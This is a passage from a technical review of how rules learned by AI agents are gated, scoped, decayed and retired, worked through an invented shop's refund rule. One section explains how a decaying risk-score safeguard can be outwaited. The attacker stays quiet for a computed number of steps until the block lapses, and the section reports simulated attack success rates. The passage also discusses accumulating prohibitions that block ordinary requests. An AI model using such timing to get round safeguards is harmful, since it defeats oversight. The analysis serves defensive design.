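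Another weakness of LiSA's counts is that they include reports outside a rule's scope. According to the paper's appendix, a language model turns each day's reported mistakes into up to three broad rules. Every report from that day then counts as support for a new rule if its label matches the rule's answer, and as a contradiction if it doesn't, whatever the report is about. Five mistakes on one day that should all have been refusals would thus give any new refusal rule enough support to pass the gate. LiSA also adds up the counts of similar rules when it merges them, so it can count one report several times. VEPA avoids both problems by counting only the labelled events that meet a rule's condition, each of them once.

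### Should local rules need evidence too?

LiSA's gate applies only to broad rules. Kim and colleagues argue that a local rule always comes from a group with conflicting labels, so the gate would suppress the warning that the rule is meant to give. LiSA instead shows the language model each local rule with its counts and lets the model judge.

The argument depends on how LiSA counts contradictions. For a local rule, it counts them across the whole group of similar cases, including those that the rule's own exception should exclude. If the shop wrote a separate rule to refuse refunds on personalised goods, the count could cover only requests for those goods. Approved refunds on other goods would no longer count against the rule, and the ordinary gate would work.

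Without a gate, a local rule can be based on just two cases. The main text requires "non-trivial support" for both labels in a group, but the appendix accepts a group of two cases with one of each label. Suppose two similar cases should both have been refused. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, there is a 32% chance that exactly one of the two labels is wrong ($2\times0.2\times0.8$). The system would then treat the error as a real conflict and write a local rule for allowing such cases.

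In the experiments with correct labels, LiSA without a gate scored 0.959, compared with 0.936 for ReasoningBank. With 20% of labels flipped, they scored 0.854 and 0.857, so the advantage of local rules seems to disappear under noise unless the broad rules are gated. The comparison is indirect because the two systems differ in other details, and Kim and colleagues did not test a version with gated local rules.

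A reasonable compromise would be to let an untested local rule send a refund request to a person but not approve the refund. An unnecessary referral would cost the shop the $1 it takes to read the request, while a wrong approval could cost it the full refund.

### Widening and narrowing a rule

Before extending the refund rule to foreign orders, the shop should run the rule on those orders in shadow mode while the staff decide, then check the results separately from the earlier cases. Suppose the version that excludes personalised goods has 194 supports and one contradiction, and the shop adds 20 foreign cases, including five where the staff refused a refund. The combined record has 209 supports and six contradictions. Its median error rate is about 3.1%, so the rule passes VEPA's usual gate even though it was wrong on a quarter of the foreign orders.

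DiscernMem collects this kind of evidence by running tasks again. After a team has used a rule, the system repeats the task once with only that rule and once with no rules. If $s(q;m)$ is the score on task $q$ with rule $m$, and $s(q;\varnothing)$ the score with no rules, the effect of the rule is

$$\Delta(q)=s(q;m)-s(q;\varnothing).$$

Each rule has one list of conditions for using it and another for avoiding it. The system adds new conditions for use only after the rule has helped on a minimum number of different tasks. Those tasks can lie outside the rule's existing conditions for use, so the system can discover that a rule is more widely useful than its author thought. Hao and colleagues also mention a simpler method from another 2026 paper, *Scope Before You Persist*, which limits each tested edit to the family of tasks it came from.

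If a rule does harm, a language model judges whether the team used it outside its conditions or whether the rule itself is faulty. If the team used it outside its conditions, the system leaves the rule's instructions unchanged and adds the exception to the list of conditions for avoiding the rule, provided that the model can name a concrete one. The conditions for using or avoiding a rule can refer only to information that the agent had before acting. For example, the shop can exclude personalised goods, but it can't exclude "customers who won't return the goods", because nobody knows that when the request arrives.

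DiscernMem narrows a rule after one counterexample but widens it only after several successes. This makes sense where the baseline is good, because a rule that is too narrow only creates extra work. But a single counterexample may be a mistake, like four of the ten refusals in the shop's log. DiscernMem never removes a condition for avoiding a rule, and that condition always overrides the conditions for using the rule. If an avoidance condition is too broad, later successes can't correct it, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. The shop could avoid this by continuing to log the rule's proposals for excluded requests and readmitting a group if it passes the gate.

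The evidence that these lists help is modest. When the researchers disabled the system's use of conditions and its matching of rules to roles, the score fell from 29.15 to 27.40 on a planning benchmark and from 81.35 to 80.20 on a coding benchmark. They tested only one small language model, and because they removed several functions together, these figures don't show how much the avoidance conditions contributed.

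### Returning to the baseline

A rule should abstain outside its tested scope, giving no answer and letting the baseline decide. This is simple for the invented shop because its staff still handle other requests. If two of the 20 daily requests in the written scope come from abroad, sending them to the staff costs $2 a day. The staff's decisions also give the shop the evidence it would need to widen the rule later.

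LiSA returns to its original guardrail if it finds no local rule and no broad rule with enough evidence. When VEPA abstains, its combined version passes the event to a language model, which can't overrule an active rule.

That language model also receives formal rules as background. It is instructed to judge whether each rule's principle applies to the event, even though the event meets no active rule's conditions. The model could therefore extend a rule beyond its scope, as the agents in Liang and colleagues' experiments did with their notes. The combined system performed better than the alternatives, so the background may well help on balance, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't report a version without it. The shop can avoid this by hiding the rule's proposal from the staff when a request is out of scope.

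Abstaining also requires the system to recognise an unfamiliar case. VEPA's fields are fixed during deployment, so it can't learn a rule about anything they don't describe. If the shop's order records have no field for the country, the assistant can't identify foreign orders, and the shop has to add the field before it can exclude them or test rules on them.

### The cost of splitting a rule

Narrow rules make fewer assumptions about untested cases, but each one has less evidence. Suppose the shop replaces its refund rule with ten rules for different product types, and the 200 logged cases divide evenly among them, giving each rule 20. Even if all 20 are supports, a rule needs 58 to reach 95% credibility that its error rate is at most 5%. With 20, there is still a 34% probability that the true rate is above 5%.

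| Number of rules | Cases for each | 95% upper limit on each error rate, with no contradictions | Days until each has 58 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.9% | 6 |
| 5 | 40 | 7.0% | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.3% | 29 |

The last column assumes 20 requests a day, divided evenly among the product types, but real requests would be divided less evenly. If one type made up 1% of the requests, its rule would need 290 days to collect 58 cases, and the staff would have to decide those requests in the meantime.

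The shop could give each new rule some credit for the old rule's record. Starting from a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean error rate of 5%, would reduce the number of clean cases required from 58 to 40. But this assumes the product types are similar, and the shop would split the rule only if it suspected they weren't.

It is usually better to split a rule only where its errors are concentrated. Kim and colleagues give a limit on what a split can achieve. If a group contains a share $p$ of all cases, and a share $\eta$ of the group should be refused, then dividing the group further can correct at most

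$$p\cdot\min(\eta,\,1-\eta)$$

of all decisions. The refund rule covers 20% of the shop's requests, and the staff refused 5% of those, so no split can correct more than 1% of all decisions ($0.2\times0.05$). If the staff approved every request for clothes, a separate rule for clothes would correct nothing and take evidence away from the main rule.

Excluding personalised goods, for example, removes five of the six known exceptions and still leaves 195 cases as evidence for the narrower rule. Ten separate rules would remove the same errors, but the shop would need about a month of requests before it could trust the other nine.

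## How should confidence fall as evidence ages?

Even a rule used only within its tested scope relies on past evidence. Suppose the invented shop's refund rule passed its gate in March and nobody has compared it with a staff decision since. By June the shop may have new customers, new products or a new returns policy, and the old log wouldn't show any of these changes. Confidence decay allows for this by lowering the confidence in a rule, or the weight of its evidence, as the evidence ages. Age alone doesn't make a rule wrong, but conditions are more likely to have changed unnoticed as time passes.

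Suppose there is the same small probability $\lambda$ each day that something changes and makes the old cases irrelevant. The probability that nothing has changed after $t$ days is then

$$w(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda},$$

where $h$ is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, the old cases have a 50% chance of still being relevant after 30 days and a 25% chance after 60.

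Under the Beta model with a uniform prior, a rule with 18 supports and two contradictions has an average estimated accuracy of 19/22, or 0.86. If conditions have changed, the shop knows as little as it did before the first case, and the estimate returns to 0.50. After one half-life, conditions are equally likely to have changed or stayed the same, so the estimate should be halfway between the two values, at 0.68. Published agent systems use simpler formulas, which give very different answers.

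### Three formulas for the same rule

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes software that keeps an AI agent running for weeks at a time. Whenever the agent looks up a stored fact, the software lowers the original confidence $c_0$ according to the fact's age:

$$c_t = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}.$$

The default half-life is 30 days. A rule that was right in 18 of 20 cases would start with a score of 0.90 and fall to 0.45 after 30 days, even if nothing had gone wrong.

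Hou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTree*, build a description of a user from past conversations. They convert each claim's confidence $c$ into log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and let these drift towards a baseline:

$$L_t = L_{\text{base}} + (L_{t-1} - L_{\text{base}})\,e^{-\lambda \Delta t} + \omega_E.$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time since the last update, and $\omega_E$ is the weight of any new evidence, which is positive if the evidence supports the rule and negative if it contradicts it. With a neutral baseline of 0.5, $L_{\text{base}}$ is zero. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the logarithm of the odds takes their square root, which gives 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75.

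The third method discounts the counts and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. After one half-life, 18 supports and two contradictions count as nine and one. The average estimated accuracy falls only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the 90% interval widens from 0.73–0.96 to 0.64–0.97.

| Method | At the start | After one half-life | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the score | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
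| Halving the log-odds | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Halving the counts (average accuracy) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Weighing the chance of a sudden change | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Halving the score treats uncertainty about a rule as evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the log indicates that approving is right for 90% of requests and refusing for 10%. A month later, halving both scores gives 45% and 5%, which no longer add up to 100% because the formula doesn't account for the shop's uncertainty. Anyone who read the 45% as a probability would conclude that the shop should now refuse these requests, although no customer or staff member has given a reason to. The formula gives the right average only if every change in conditions makes the rule wrong in every case.

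Halving the score does less harm when a system uses it only to choose between memories. In Brady's system, if two facts have the same key, a clean-up routine keeps the one with the higher confidence, so a newer fact eventually replaces an older one. Halving causes problems when a developer compares the decayed score with a threshold meant for fresh evidence.

The log-odds method avoids this mistake, but it needs a sensible baseline. In the shop's invented log, staff approved 90% of requests outside the rule's scope, so an approval rule with no relevant record would probably still be right about nine times in ten. Pulling its confidence towards 0.5 would be too pessimistic. Like any single score, the result also doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

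Discounted counts keep that information and work with gates that already use counts. Ageing hardly changes the average, but it can change the result of a stricter gate. With 58 clean cases, there is a 5% probability that a rule's error rate is above 5%. One half-life later, the 58 cases count as 29, and the probability rises to 21%.

Discounted counts assume that old cases lose relevance gradually. That suits changes in customers' habits better than a new returns policy, which can make the whole record useless overnight. After one half-life, discounted counts give a probability of less than 1% that the rule with 18 supports has an accuracy below 0.5. If there is a 50% chance that a sudden change has made the record irrelevant, that probability is about 25%. I would use discounted counts for ordinary ageing and withdraw a rule's authority at once when the shop knows that a policy has changed.

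Whichever formula a developer chooses, it is best to apply it when the system reads the record, as Brady does, and leave the stored values unchanged. If the half-life turns out to be wrong, the developer can then recalculate confidence with a better one.

### Days or cases?

A system can also discount old evidence each time a new case arrives. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, use this method for an agent that tracks whether claims are true. With a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, each new case updates the counts as follows:

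$$s \leftarrow \gamma s + y, \qquad c \leftarrow \gamma c + (1-y),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a support and 0 for a contradiction. The sum of the two counts is the effective sample size, the number of fresh cases that the discounted record is worth. It shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ and grows by one with every case, so it stops growing when the loss equals the gain:

$$N = \gamma N + 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

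With a factor of 0.95, the effective sample size can never exceed 20, even after a million cases. A gate that needs 58 clean cases will therefore never open, even for a rule that has never made a mistake. Other factors give these results:

| Factor per case | Largest effective sample size | Half-life in cases | Clean cases needed to pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | it never passes |
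| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 85 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 60 |
| 1 (no decay) | no limit | none | 58 |

Decay per case also ages evidence much faster for busy rules than for quiet ones. With a factor of 0.95, the refund rule would lose half of its old evidence in less than a day, while a rule that fires once a month would take more than a year. Evidence for a rule that never fires wouldn't age at all. Prices and policies usually change over time regardless of how often a rule fires, so decay per day makes more sense for most rules. Decay per case is better where using the rule causes the change, as when more customers learn how to cheat with each instant refund.

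Decay per day has a limit of its own. If a rule gets $r$ fresh labelled cases a day, its effective sample size settles at

$$N = \frac{r}{1-2^{-1/h}} \approx 1.44\,r\,h.$$

At 20 cases a day and a half-life of 30 days, the effective sample is about 876, which is plenty. But once the refund rule acts alone, only the requests held out for staff to decide provide fresh independent labels. A 10% holdout provides two a day, for an effective sample of about 88. A 5% holdout gives only about 44, so even a flawless rule would eventually drop below the 58-case threshold. The shop would then have to hold out more requests, accept a half-life of at least 40 days, or set a lower bar for keeping authority than for gaining it. With the same 30-day half-life, a rule that fires once a month can never have an effective sample above two.

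Chong and colleagues use both kinds of decay. Their first formula assumes an observation at every step. A later one also discounts on steps without an observation, so that the system can drop claims it no longer receives observations about.

The researchers tested different decay factors in a simulation of 100 claims. Each claim had an 80% chance of receiving support for the first 500 steps and a 20% chance afterwards. With a factor of 0.95, the estimates were noisier but recovered quickly after the change. With a factor of 0.999, they were the most accurate before the change but recovered even more slowly than with no decay. The researchers attribute this to the factor's memory of 1,000 steps. But by their formula, 500 observations discounted at 0.999 count as only 394, compared with 500 in the system without decay. The slow recovery probably has another cause, such as the starting values,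 and it isn't a good reason to avoid mild decay.

*Many Steps into One* (2026) shows what can go wrong without decay by analysing counters that go up by one after a success and down by one after a failure. If a rule that has built up 100 points starts failing 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.2 points per case, so it needs about 500 cases to lose them all. If it fails less than half the time, its score tends to rise, and the system may never retire it.

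### Different rates for different beliefs

A single half-life can't suit both a customer's profession and what that customer wants this afternoon. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, divide an assistant's beliefs about a user into three layers. Stable beliefs concern lasting values, contextual ones apply to a particular project or subject, and transient ones concern the goals of one session. Each layer has its own decay rate per day:

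| Layer | Decay rate | Half-life | Weight left after nine days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.01 | 69 days | 91% |
| Contextual | 0.1 | 7 days | 41% |
| Transient | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 1% |

The confidence in a belief is

$$c_0\,\sigma\,e^{-\gamma(t-t_0)},$$

where $c_0$ is its original confidence, $t_0$ the last time something confirmed it, and $\gamma$ the rate for its layer. The factor $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, comes from a small neural network that follows the history of the conversation. This is the same kind of decay towards zero as in Springdrift. Here, though, the decayed confidence is mainly a weight that makes up 20% of the score for retrieving a belief, so a low value makes the belief less likely to come up and doesn't mean that it is false.

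In the invented shop, a rule based on the written refund policy might belong in the slow group, a rule about a supplier's faulty lamps in the middle one, and a rule for a weekend sale in the fast one. The assistant's language model could propose a group for each rule, but somebody should check each choice, because the sale rule would keep most of its weight for months if it were put in the slow group. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the model that reads each message identified the right timescale 79% of the time.

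The researchers chose each of the three rates by trying three values on a validation set, data kept apart from training and final testing. When they let the system learn the rates along with the rest of the network, all three moved towards about 0.08, a half-life of nine days. The share of users' genuine preference changes that the system accepted then fell by 3.1 percentage points. In a separate test, removing the division into layers lowered performance by 5.4 points. These results support having several rates more than the particular values chosen, because the nearest alternatives tested were about three times higher or lower.

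They also came from synthetic conversations, in which a program decided when preferences changed. A half-life that fits the program's schedule may not fit real people. The researchers later replayed the histories of 40 real users with the rates unchanged, and the full system still did better than a simpler memory. But the histories covered only two to three weeks. A stable belief keeps at least 81% of its weight over that time, so the replay was a weak test of the 69-day half-life.

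### Estimating a half-life from failed rules

A developer with records of earlier rules can estimate how often conditions change. Suppose the invented shop has used 40 learned rules for a combined 6,000 days, and 12 of them stopped being right because something changed. The estimated rate and half-life are

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{12}{6000} = 0.002 \text{ per day}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{0.002} \approx 347 \text{ days}.$$

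The 6,000 days have to include the days in use of the 28 rules that still work. If the 12 failed rules lasted 1,500 days in total and the shop counted only those days, it would get a half-life of 87 days. The shop should also leave out rules that were bad from the start and passed their test by luck, because their failures have nothing to do with age.

With twelve failures, the 95% interval for the half-life is still wide, at roughly 200 to 670 days. Separate estimates for policy rules and supplier rules would be more relevant but less certain. With only three failures in a group, the upper end of the interval would be 14 times the lower end. If no rule had failed in 6,000 days, the rule of three would put the daily failure rate below 3/6,000 and the half-life above 1,386 days.

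A half-life of 347 days doesn't mean that a rule can safely run unchecked for 347 days. By then there is a 50% chance that it has failed. Suppose a rule is wrong 2% of the time while conditions last and 50% of the time after they change. To keep its expected error rate at or below 5%, the shop can accept at most a 6.25% chance of a change:

$$0.02 + 0.48\,(1-w) \le 0.05 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; 1-w \le 0.0625.$$

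At a rate of 0.002 per day, the chance of a change reaches that level after about 32 days. The shop therefore needs fresh cases roughly once a month, even though a typical rule lasts most of a year.

This calculation assumes that a change is equally likely on every day. If the shop reviews its refund policy each January, the risk is concentrated there. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an alternative called Weibull decay, which adds a shape parameter $\kappa$ and a time scale $\eta$:

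$$w(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\kappa}}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, this is ordinary decay with a constant half-life. A higher value delays most of the forgetting, and a lower one brings more of it forward. The shop would need data on many failed rules to estimate this extra parameter. If a review date is known, it is simpler to put it in the calendar.

Another method is to replay an old log with several half-lives and see which one best predicts the staff's next decisions. The shop should then test the chosen value on a later part of the log, since the best score among several candidates will be partly due to luck. The test should also include gaps of different lengths between uses of a rule, because a half-life that works for gaps of a few days may be wrong for a rule nobody has used since last summer.

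### Half-lives tested and half-lives chosen

Most published numbers have much weaker support than such a replay would provide. Brady checked mathematical properties of Springdrift's decay formula but didn't compare the 30-day default half-life with other values. The one deployment lasted 23 days with a single operator, so no fact stored during it could reach one half-life. Hou and colleagues set different decay rates for different types of claim, and reduce the rate to zero for some that should last. Their experiments tested how the system organises and retrieves memories, and don't show whether those rates are right.

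Some designers borrow decay rates from human memory. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) notes that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found people's retention falls roughly exponentially with time. *FadeMem* (2026) sets its basic rate to approximate human short-term memory and makes important memories fade more slowly. This may be a reasonable way to decide what to keep when storage is limited, but how quickly people forget word lists has no obvious connection with how often a shop changes its refund policy.

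*Fortunate Recall* (2026) sets decay rates separately for 11 categories of personal fact. Half-lives range from 19 days for identity and relationships to five for obligations and four for practical arrangements. After six months, a fact about someone's identity has 0.2% of its original weight. That is far too low as a probability that the fact is still true, and it could also be too low as a weight if the user mentions an allergy or a disability only once. One version of the paper had the wrong rate for the miscellaneous category, but correcting it changed none of the reported results because so few facts belonged to that category. The benchmark therefore couldn't show which rate was better.

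Researchers have tested decay in a few other systems. *Caching for the Future* (2026) describes a memory in which different types of information decay at different rates. Removing this feature changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but it reduced the system's advantage on a measure of generalisation from 10.8 points to 1.9. The test included time intervals withheld from calibration, which makes it more convincing than a good fit to intervals used in calibration. The result supports type-specific decay but doesn't establish that any particular half-life is best.

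More elaborate decay methods aren't necessarily better. *CAMeR* (2026) trained a small neural network to choose a decay factor for each memory from its weight, how often the agent used it and how recently. The network did not beat a fixed factor of 0.99, and *CAMeR* concludes that the network would need more training data. A shop with 12 failed rules has far less data, so it should probably use one or two half-lives and revise them as more rules fail.

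### Decay also forgets warnings

The main objection to decay is that it discards evidence of danger as readily as evidence of safety. Suppose the shop has a wave of fraud every December, and last year's wave produced ten cases that contradicted the rule. With a half-life of 30 days, those cases together count as about 0.002 of a case by the following December, so the rule's record looks almost free of contradictions just before the next wave.

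An agent can also lose the records it would need to recover a warning. In *Let Them Sleep* (2026), an agent groups its recent failures, turns each group into a short constraint, and deletes the failure records. The constraints then lose weight, and the agent retires any that fall below a threshold, so that old lessons "have to be re-earned". But a constraint that works prevents the failures that would have shown why the agent still needs it, so the agent may have to repeat the mistake to relearn the lesson. Keeping the original records would at least let someone check them before the agent retires the constraint.

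Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, prove a precise version of this objection for agents that work through long series of tasks without supervision. In their model, a safeguard keeps a risk score $R$ and updates it once per step:

$$R_i = \max(r_i,\ \gamma R_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is the risk observed in the current step and $\gamma$ is the decay factor. The safeguard blocks certain actions while the score is at or above a threshold $\theta$. If a warning raises the score to $\rho$ and nothing suspicious follows, the score after $k$ steps is $\gamma^k\rho$. The block ends at the first step where this is below $\theta$:

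$$k^{*} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(\rho/\theta)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

With a decay factor of 0.9, an initial risk of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the block ends after seven steps, when the score falls from 0.53 to 0.48. Anyone who wants the blocked action only has to behave well for that long, whether the agent runs for 20 steps or 20,000. A factor of 0.99 extends the wait to 69 steps but doesn't remove the problem.

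Wu and colleagues confirmed this in simulated tasks with a factor of 0.7, a warning of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, for which the formula gives two steps. The safeguard blocked every attack after one quiet step but none after two, when 97% of attacks succeeded. When the score didn't decay, no attack succeeded after one, two or four quiet steps, and the agent still completed 95.5% to 97.5% of the corresponding harmless tasks. They ran each condition on 200 attacks with one random seed and one combination of models, so the percentages may differ in other setups, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

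In the full system, a warning stops fading only after a definite violation that a program can check, such as tampering with the agent's memory or resubmitting rejected work without a new authorisation. If a language model merely flags something as suspicious, the warning still fades. This seems sensible, because a safeguard that kept every vague warning at full strength would soon block a lot of ordinary work.

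### Letting permissions fade and prohibitions stand

A developer could apply the same distinction to learned rules by letting confidence in permissions fall with age while keeping prohibitions in force until someone reviews them. A wrong permission is usually harder to undo than a wrong refusal, which is also the reason for setting stricter thresholds for permissions.

Fresh evidence is also scarcer for a prohibition, since the log has no outcomes for the actions it prevented. Decay would then lower confidence in the prohibition, even though the evidence may be missing because the prohibition is working.

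The drawback is that prohibitions accumulate. Suppose an agent learns one a month and each blocks a random 1% of requests. After two years, the 24 prohibitions together would block about 21% of requests, including many that are no longer dangerous. Some prohibitions may have been mistakes from the start. DiscernMem, the system for teams of agents, already has this problem because it never removes a condition for avoiding a rule.

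An attacker can exploit permanent prohibitions too. Wu and colleagues tested what happens if someone triggers the non-decaying block purely to disrupt the agent. Their full system did not complete every task in any of the test runs, while the same agent without the outer safeguard did so in all of them. The full system had no procedure for lifting the block. They conclude that a block should end only through an explicit, authenticated clearance for a specific danger. In the shop, a named manager might lift the ban on instant refunds for one supplier's lamps after checking that the fault is gone, while leaving every other prohibition in place.

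The age of evidence can still help decide which prohibitions to review first. When a prohibition's evidence has lost most of its weight, the system can add the prohibition to a manager's review list without lifting it. The list should include the original cases with their dates, so that a manager who sees ten frauds from last December will know not to lift the prohibition in November.

Reviews are easier when a prohibition sends cases to a person instead of refusing them outright, because the person's decisions show whether the prohibition is still needed. Suppose the shop's exception for personalised goods sends one request a day to the staff, which costs $1 a day, and a manager can review the exception by reading ten of the staff's decisions at $4 each, or $40 in total. If one such exception in ten is obsolete, a review saves an average of ten cents a day and takes 400 days to pay for itself,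 so it isn't urgent. An agent that refuses prescription renewals outright needs much more frequent reviews.

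## When should a rule be retested, demoted or retired?

A half-life describes how quickly old evidence loses weight, but it doesn't make anyone test the rule again. The invented shop also needs triggers for revalidation, which means testing an active rule on fresh cases. A trigger can be a date, a change the shop knows about, or an alarm that goes off when results start to look different. Each misses some failures, so a rule that pays out money should have all three.

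### An expiry date

Suppose the refund rule has 200 clean supports and its counts halve every 90 days. It needs 58 to pass the 95% gate. If no fresh evidence arrives, the record falls to that level after $t$ days:

$$200 \cdot 2^{-t/90} = 58 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; t = 90\,\log_2\frac{200}{58} \approx 161.$$

On the day the rule becomes active, the shop can therefore set it to expire a little over five months later. Doubling the evidence postpones the date by only one half-life. A rule with 400 clean supports would last 251 days, and one with 100 would last 71.

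When a rule expires because its evidence is too old, the shop should demote it but keep its record, since nobody has shown that the rule is wrong. Staff would go back to deciding the requests while the rule runs in shadow mode. If the rule is still good, it could collect 58 clean cases in three days. At $1 a request, this would cost about $60 and renew the rule for another 90 days. A small holdout would avoid the interruption, since one clean case every other day would keep the record above 58 indefinitely.

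An expiry date triggers a retest even if nobody notices a problem, but the date stays the same whatever happens in the meantime. If the shop tests a rule every 90 days and something changes on a random day, the rule runs for another 45 days on average before the next test. At an error rate of 20%, it would make about 180 wrong decisions in that time, which would cost $5,400 at $30 each. The shop would also spend time retesting rules even when nothing had changed.

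### A known change

The shop can react sooner to a change it knows about, such as a new language model, order system, price list or law. Each rule should come with a list of what it depends on, so that someone can work out which rules the change affects. The refund rule depends on the written refund policy and on the order system's amounts and dates. It doesn't depend on the language model, because a program can check both parts of its condition. A rule with the condition "the customer reports damage" depends on the model, which has to interpret the customer's message.

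After a software change, the shop can replay logged requests through the old and new versions on the same day. A person then needs to read only the requests where the two versions' proposals differ. Replay doesn't help after a change in the law or the refund policy, because the staff's past decisions followed the old law or policy. In that case, the shop should suspend the learned rule when the change takes effect and collect new staff decisions.

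A new model can make a skill outdated even if the tasks stay the same. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent while also revising its library of written skills. Of the 318 retired skills in the published data, 57.2% had earlier reached "stable", the system's highest grade. The paper calls this delayed obsolescence and attributes it most often to rigid procedures that had once helped the agent but later hindered it. The model changed throughout training, whereas a shop might replace its model once or twice a year, so the percentage doesn't apply there. The finding is still a good reason to retest any skill that a new model will read.

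This trigger misses changes that nobody announces, such as a fraudster's new way to cheat the shop. It also misses announced changes that nobody connects with the rule, for instance when a supplier mentions a new type of glass in a newsletter and the lamps start arriving broken.

### How long errors go unnoticed

The shop has to keep checking some of the rule's decisions to catch an unannounced change. Suppose the staff check 5% of the 20 daily requests, which is one request a day, chosen at random. If the error rate jumps to 20%, they will find the first error after about five days on average. By then the rule will have made about 20 wrong decisions.

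More generally, let $f$ be the number of times the rule fires each day, $a$ the share that staff check, and $e$ the error rate. The averages are

$$\text{days until the first error found} = \frac{1}{a f e}, \qquad \text{errors made by then} = f e \cdot \frac{1}{a f e} = \frac{1}{a}.$$

The average number of errors the rule makes before the staff find one depends only on the share of requests they check. If the error rate rose to 10% instead of 20%, they would need ten days to find the first error, but the rule would still have made about 20 errors by then. Checking two requests a day instead of one would halve that number and cost another $1 a day.

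There is also a 5% chance that the staff need more than 15 days, in which time the rule would make about 60 errors and cost the shop $1,800. The calculation assumes that they recognise an error when they see it and don't have to wait for the return period to end.

### A drift test, step by step

Drift is a change in the cases, the environment or the right answers after the shop has gathered its evidence. One error doesn't prove drift, because if the refund rule has always been wrong 2% of the time, one check a day will find an error every 50 days on average. Drift tests, such as the standard CUSUM ("cumulative sum") test, therefore look for errors that come closer together than they used to.

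The shop first chooses two error rates that it wants to tell apart, here 2% and 20%. An error is ten times as probable at the higher rate. A correct decision is only slightly less probable, at 80% compared with 98%. Taking logarithms of these ratios, an error is about 11 times as strong a sign of the higher rate as a correct decision is of the lower one. Each checked decision therefore changes the score $S$ as follows:

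$$S \leftarrow \begin{cases} S + 11 & \text{if the decision was wrong,} \\ \max(0,\ S - 1) & \text{if it was right.} \end{cases}$$

The alarm goes off at 12 points. Suppose the score is zero and the staff find an error on Monday, which raises the score to 11. Four correct decisions bring it down to 7 by Friday. Another error on Saturday raises it to 18 and sets off the alarm. If the rule had instead made 11 correct decisions in a row after the first error, the score would have returned to zero.

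The score can't go below zero because a long run of correct decisions would otherwise push it far down. After a good year, the rule could then make dozens of errors before the alarm went off.

With this threshold, the alarm goes off when the staff find a second error within 11 checks of the previous one. If the true error rate is $p$, the average number of checks before an alarm is

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{11}}\right).$$

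This is about 301 checks at 2% and 10.5 at 20%. The shop could also respond to the first error by checking all 20 requests the next day, and sound the alarm if at least two of them are wrong. With one routine check a day, the three methods compare as follows:

| | Alarm at the first error | CUSUM | First error, then a full day of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms, at 2% errors | 50 days | 301 days | about 850 days |
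| Average time to an alarm, at 20% errors | 5 days | 10.5 days | 6.4 days |
| Wrong decisions by then | 20 | 42 | 26 |

The last method does better than CUSUM on every line because it collects more evidence when there is a reason to. It costs about $20 each time the staff find an error, less than one wrong refund. CUSUM is more useful when extra checks are expensive or slow.

### What an alarm can miss

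An average error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 10% of requests concern one supplier's lamps, and the error rate for those rises from 2% to 30%. The rule's overall error rate then rises only to 4.8%. CUSUM would need about 71 days to detect this, so the shop should also keep separate scores for the groups it worries about most. Detection is also slow for a rule that fires once a month. Even if the staff check every decision and the error rate rises to 20%, the alarm takes more than ten months on average.

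Some alarms need no labels because they track the inputs or how often the rule fires. If the refund rule normally fires 20 times a day, it would fire eight times or fewer by chance on only about 0.2% of days. A renamed field in the order system is a more likely explanation, and the shop could find it the same afternoon. But such an alarm can't detect when the right answer changes, and a public holiday might also set it off.

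Hospitals have had these problems with clinical AI. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of AI systems after their development. In one study, the patient data drifted in clinically important ways, but overall performance did not obviously fall. In another, the model's risk estimates became less accurate, but it still separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before.

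A model that still works can also appear to get worse. If it warns that a patient is in danger and staff prevent the harm, the record shows a warning followed by no harm, which looks like a false alarm. One of the reviewed studies showed that accounting for this effect could prevent harmful decisions to retrain a model. The invented shop could make the same mistake with a rule that sends suspicious requests to a manager. If fraudsters notice and stop trying, most of the requests the rule still flags will be honest, and the shop might retire a rule that is working. Where it is safe, the shop could suspend the rule for a random share of customers to see whether fraud returns.

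### Narrow, demote, then retire

After an alarm, the next decision is how much of the rule to withdraw. EvoBelief, the game-playing agent built by Wang and colleagues, follows a fixed order. It first narrows the rule to the situations that the surviving evidence still supports. If that evidence would not be enough to validate a new rule, it then demotes the rule but keeps the evidence. It retires the rule only when repeated counterexamples have left the rule with no supporting evidence.

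Suppose the shop has 120 fresh staff decisions on requests in the refund rule's scope, including nine refusals. Eight of the refusals are among 12 requests for one supplier's lamps. Without the lamps, the rule has 107 supports and one contradiction, and it needs only 91 supports when there is one contradiction. The shop can exclude the lamps and keep the rest of the rule, but it should confirm the narrower rule on new cases. If the nine refusals had nothing in common, the rule would have 111 supports, too few for nine contradictions, and the shop would have to demote the whole rule.

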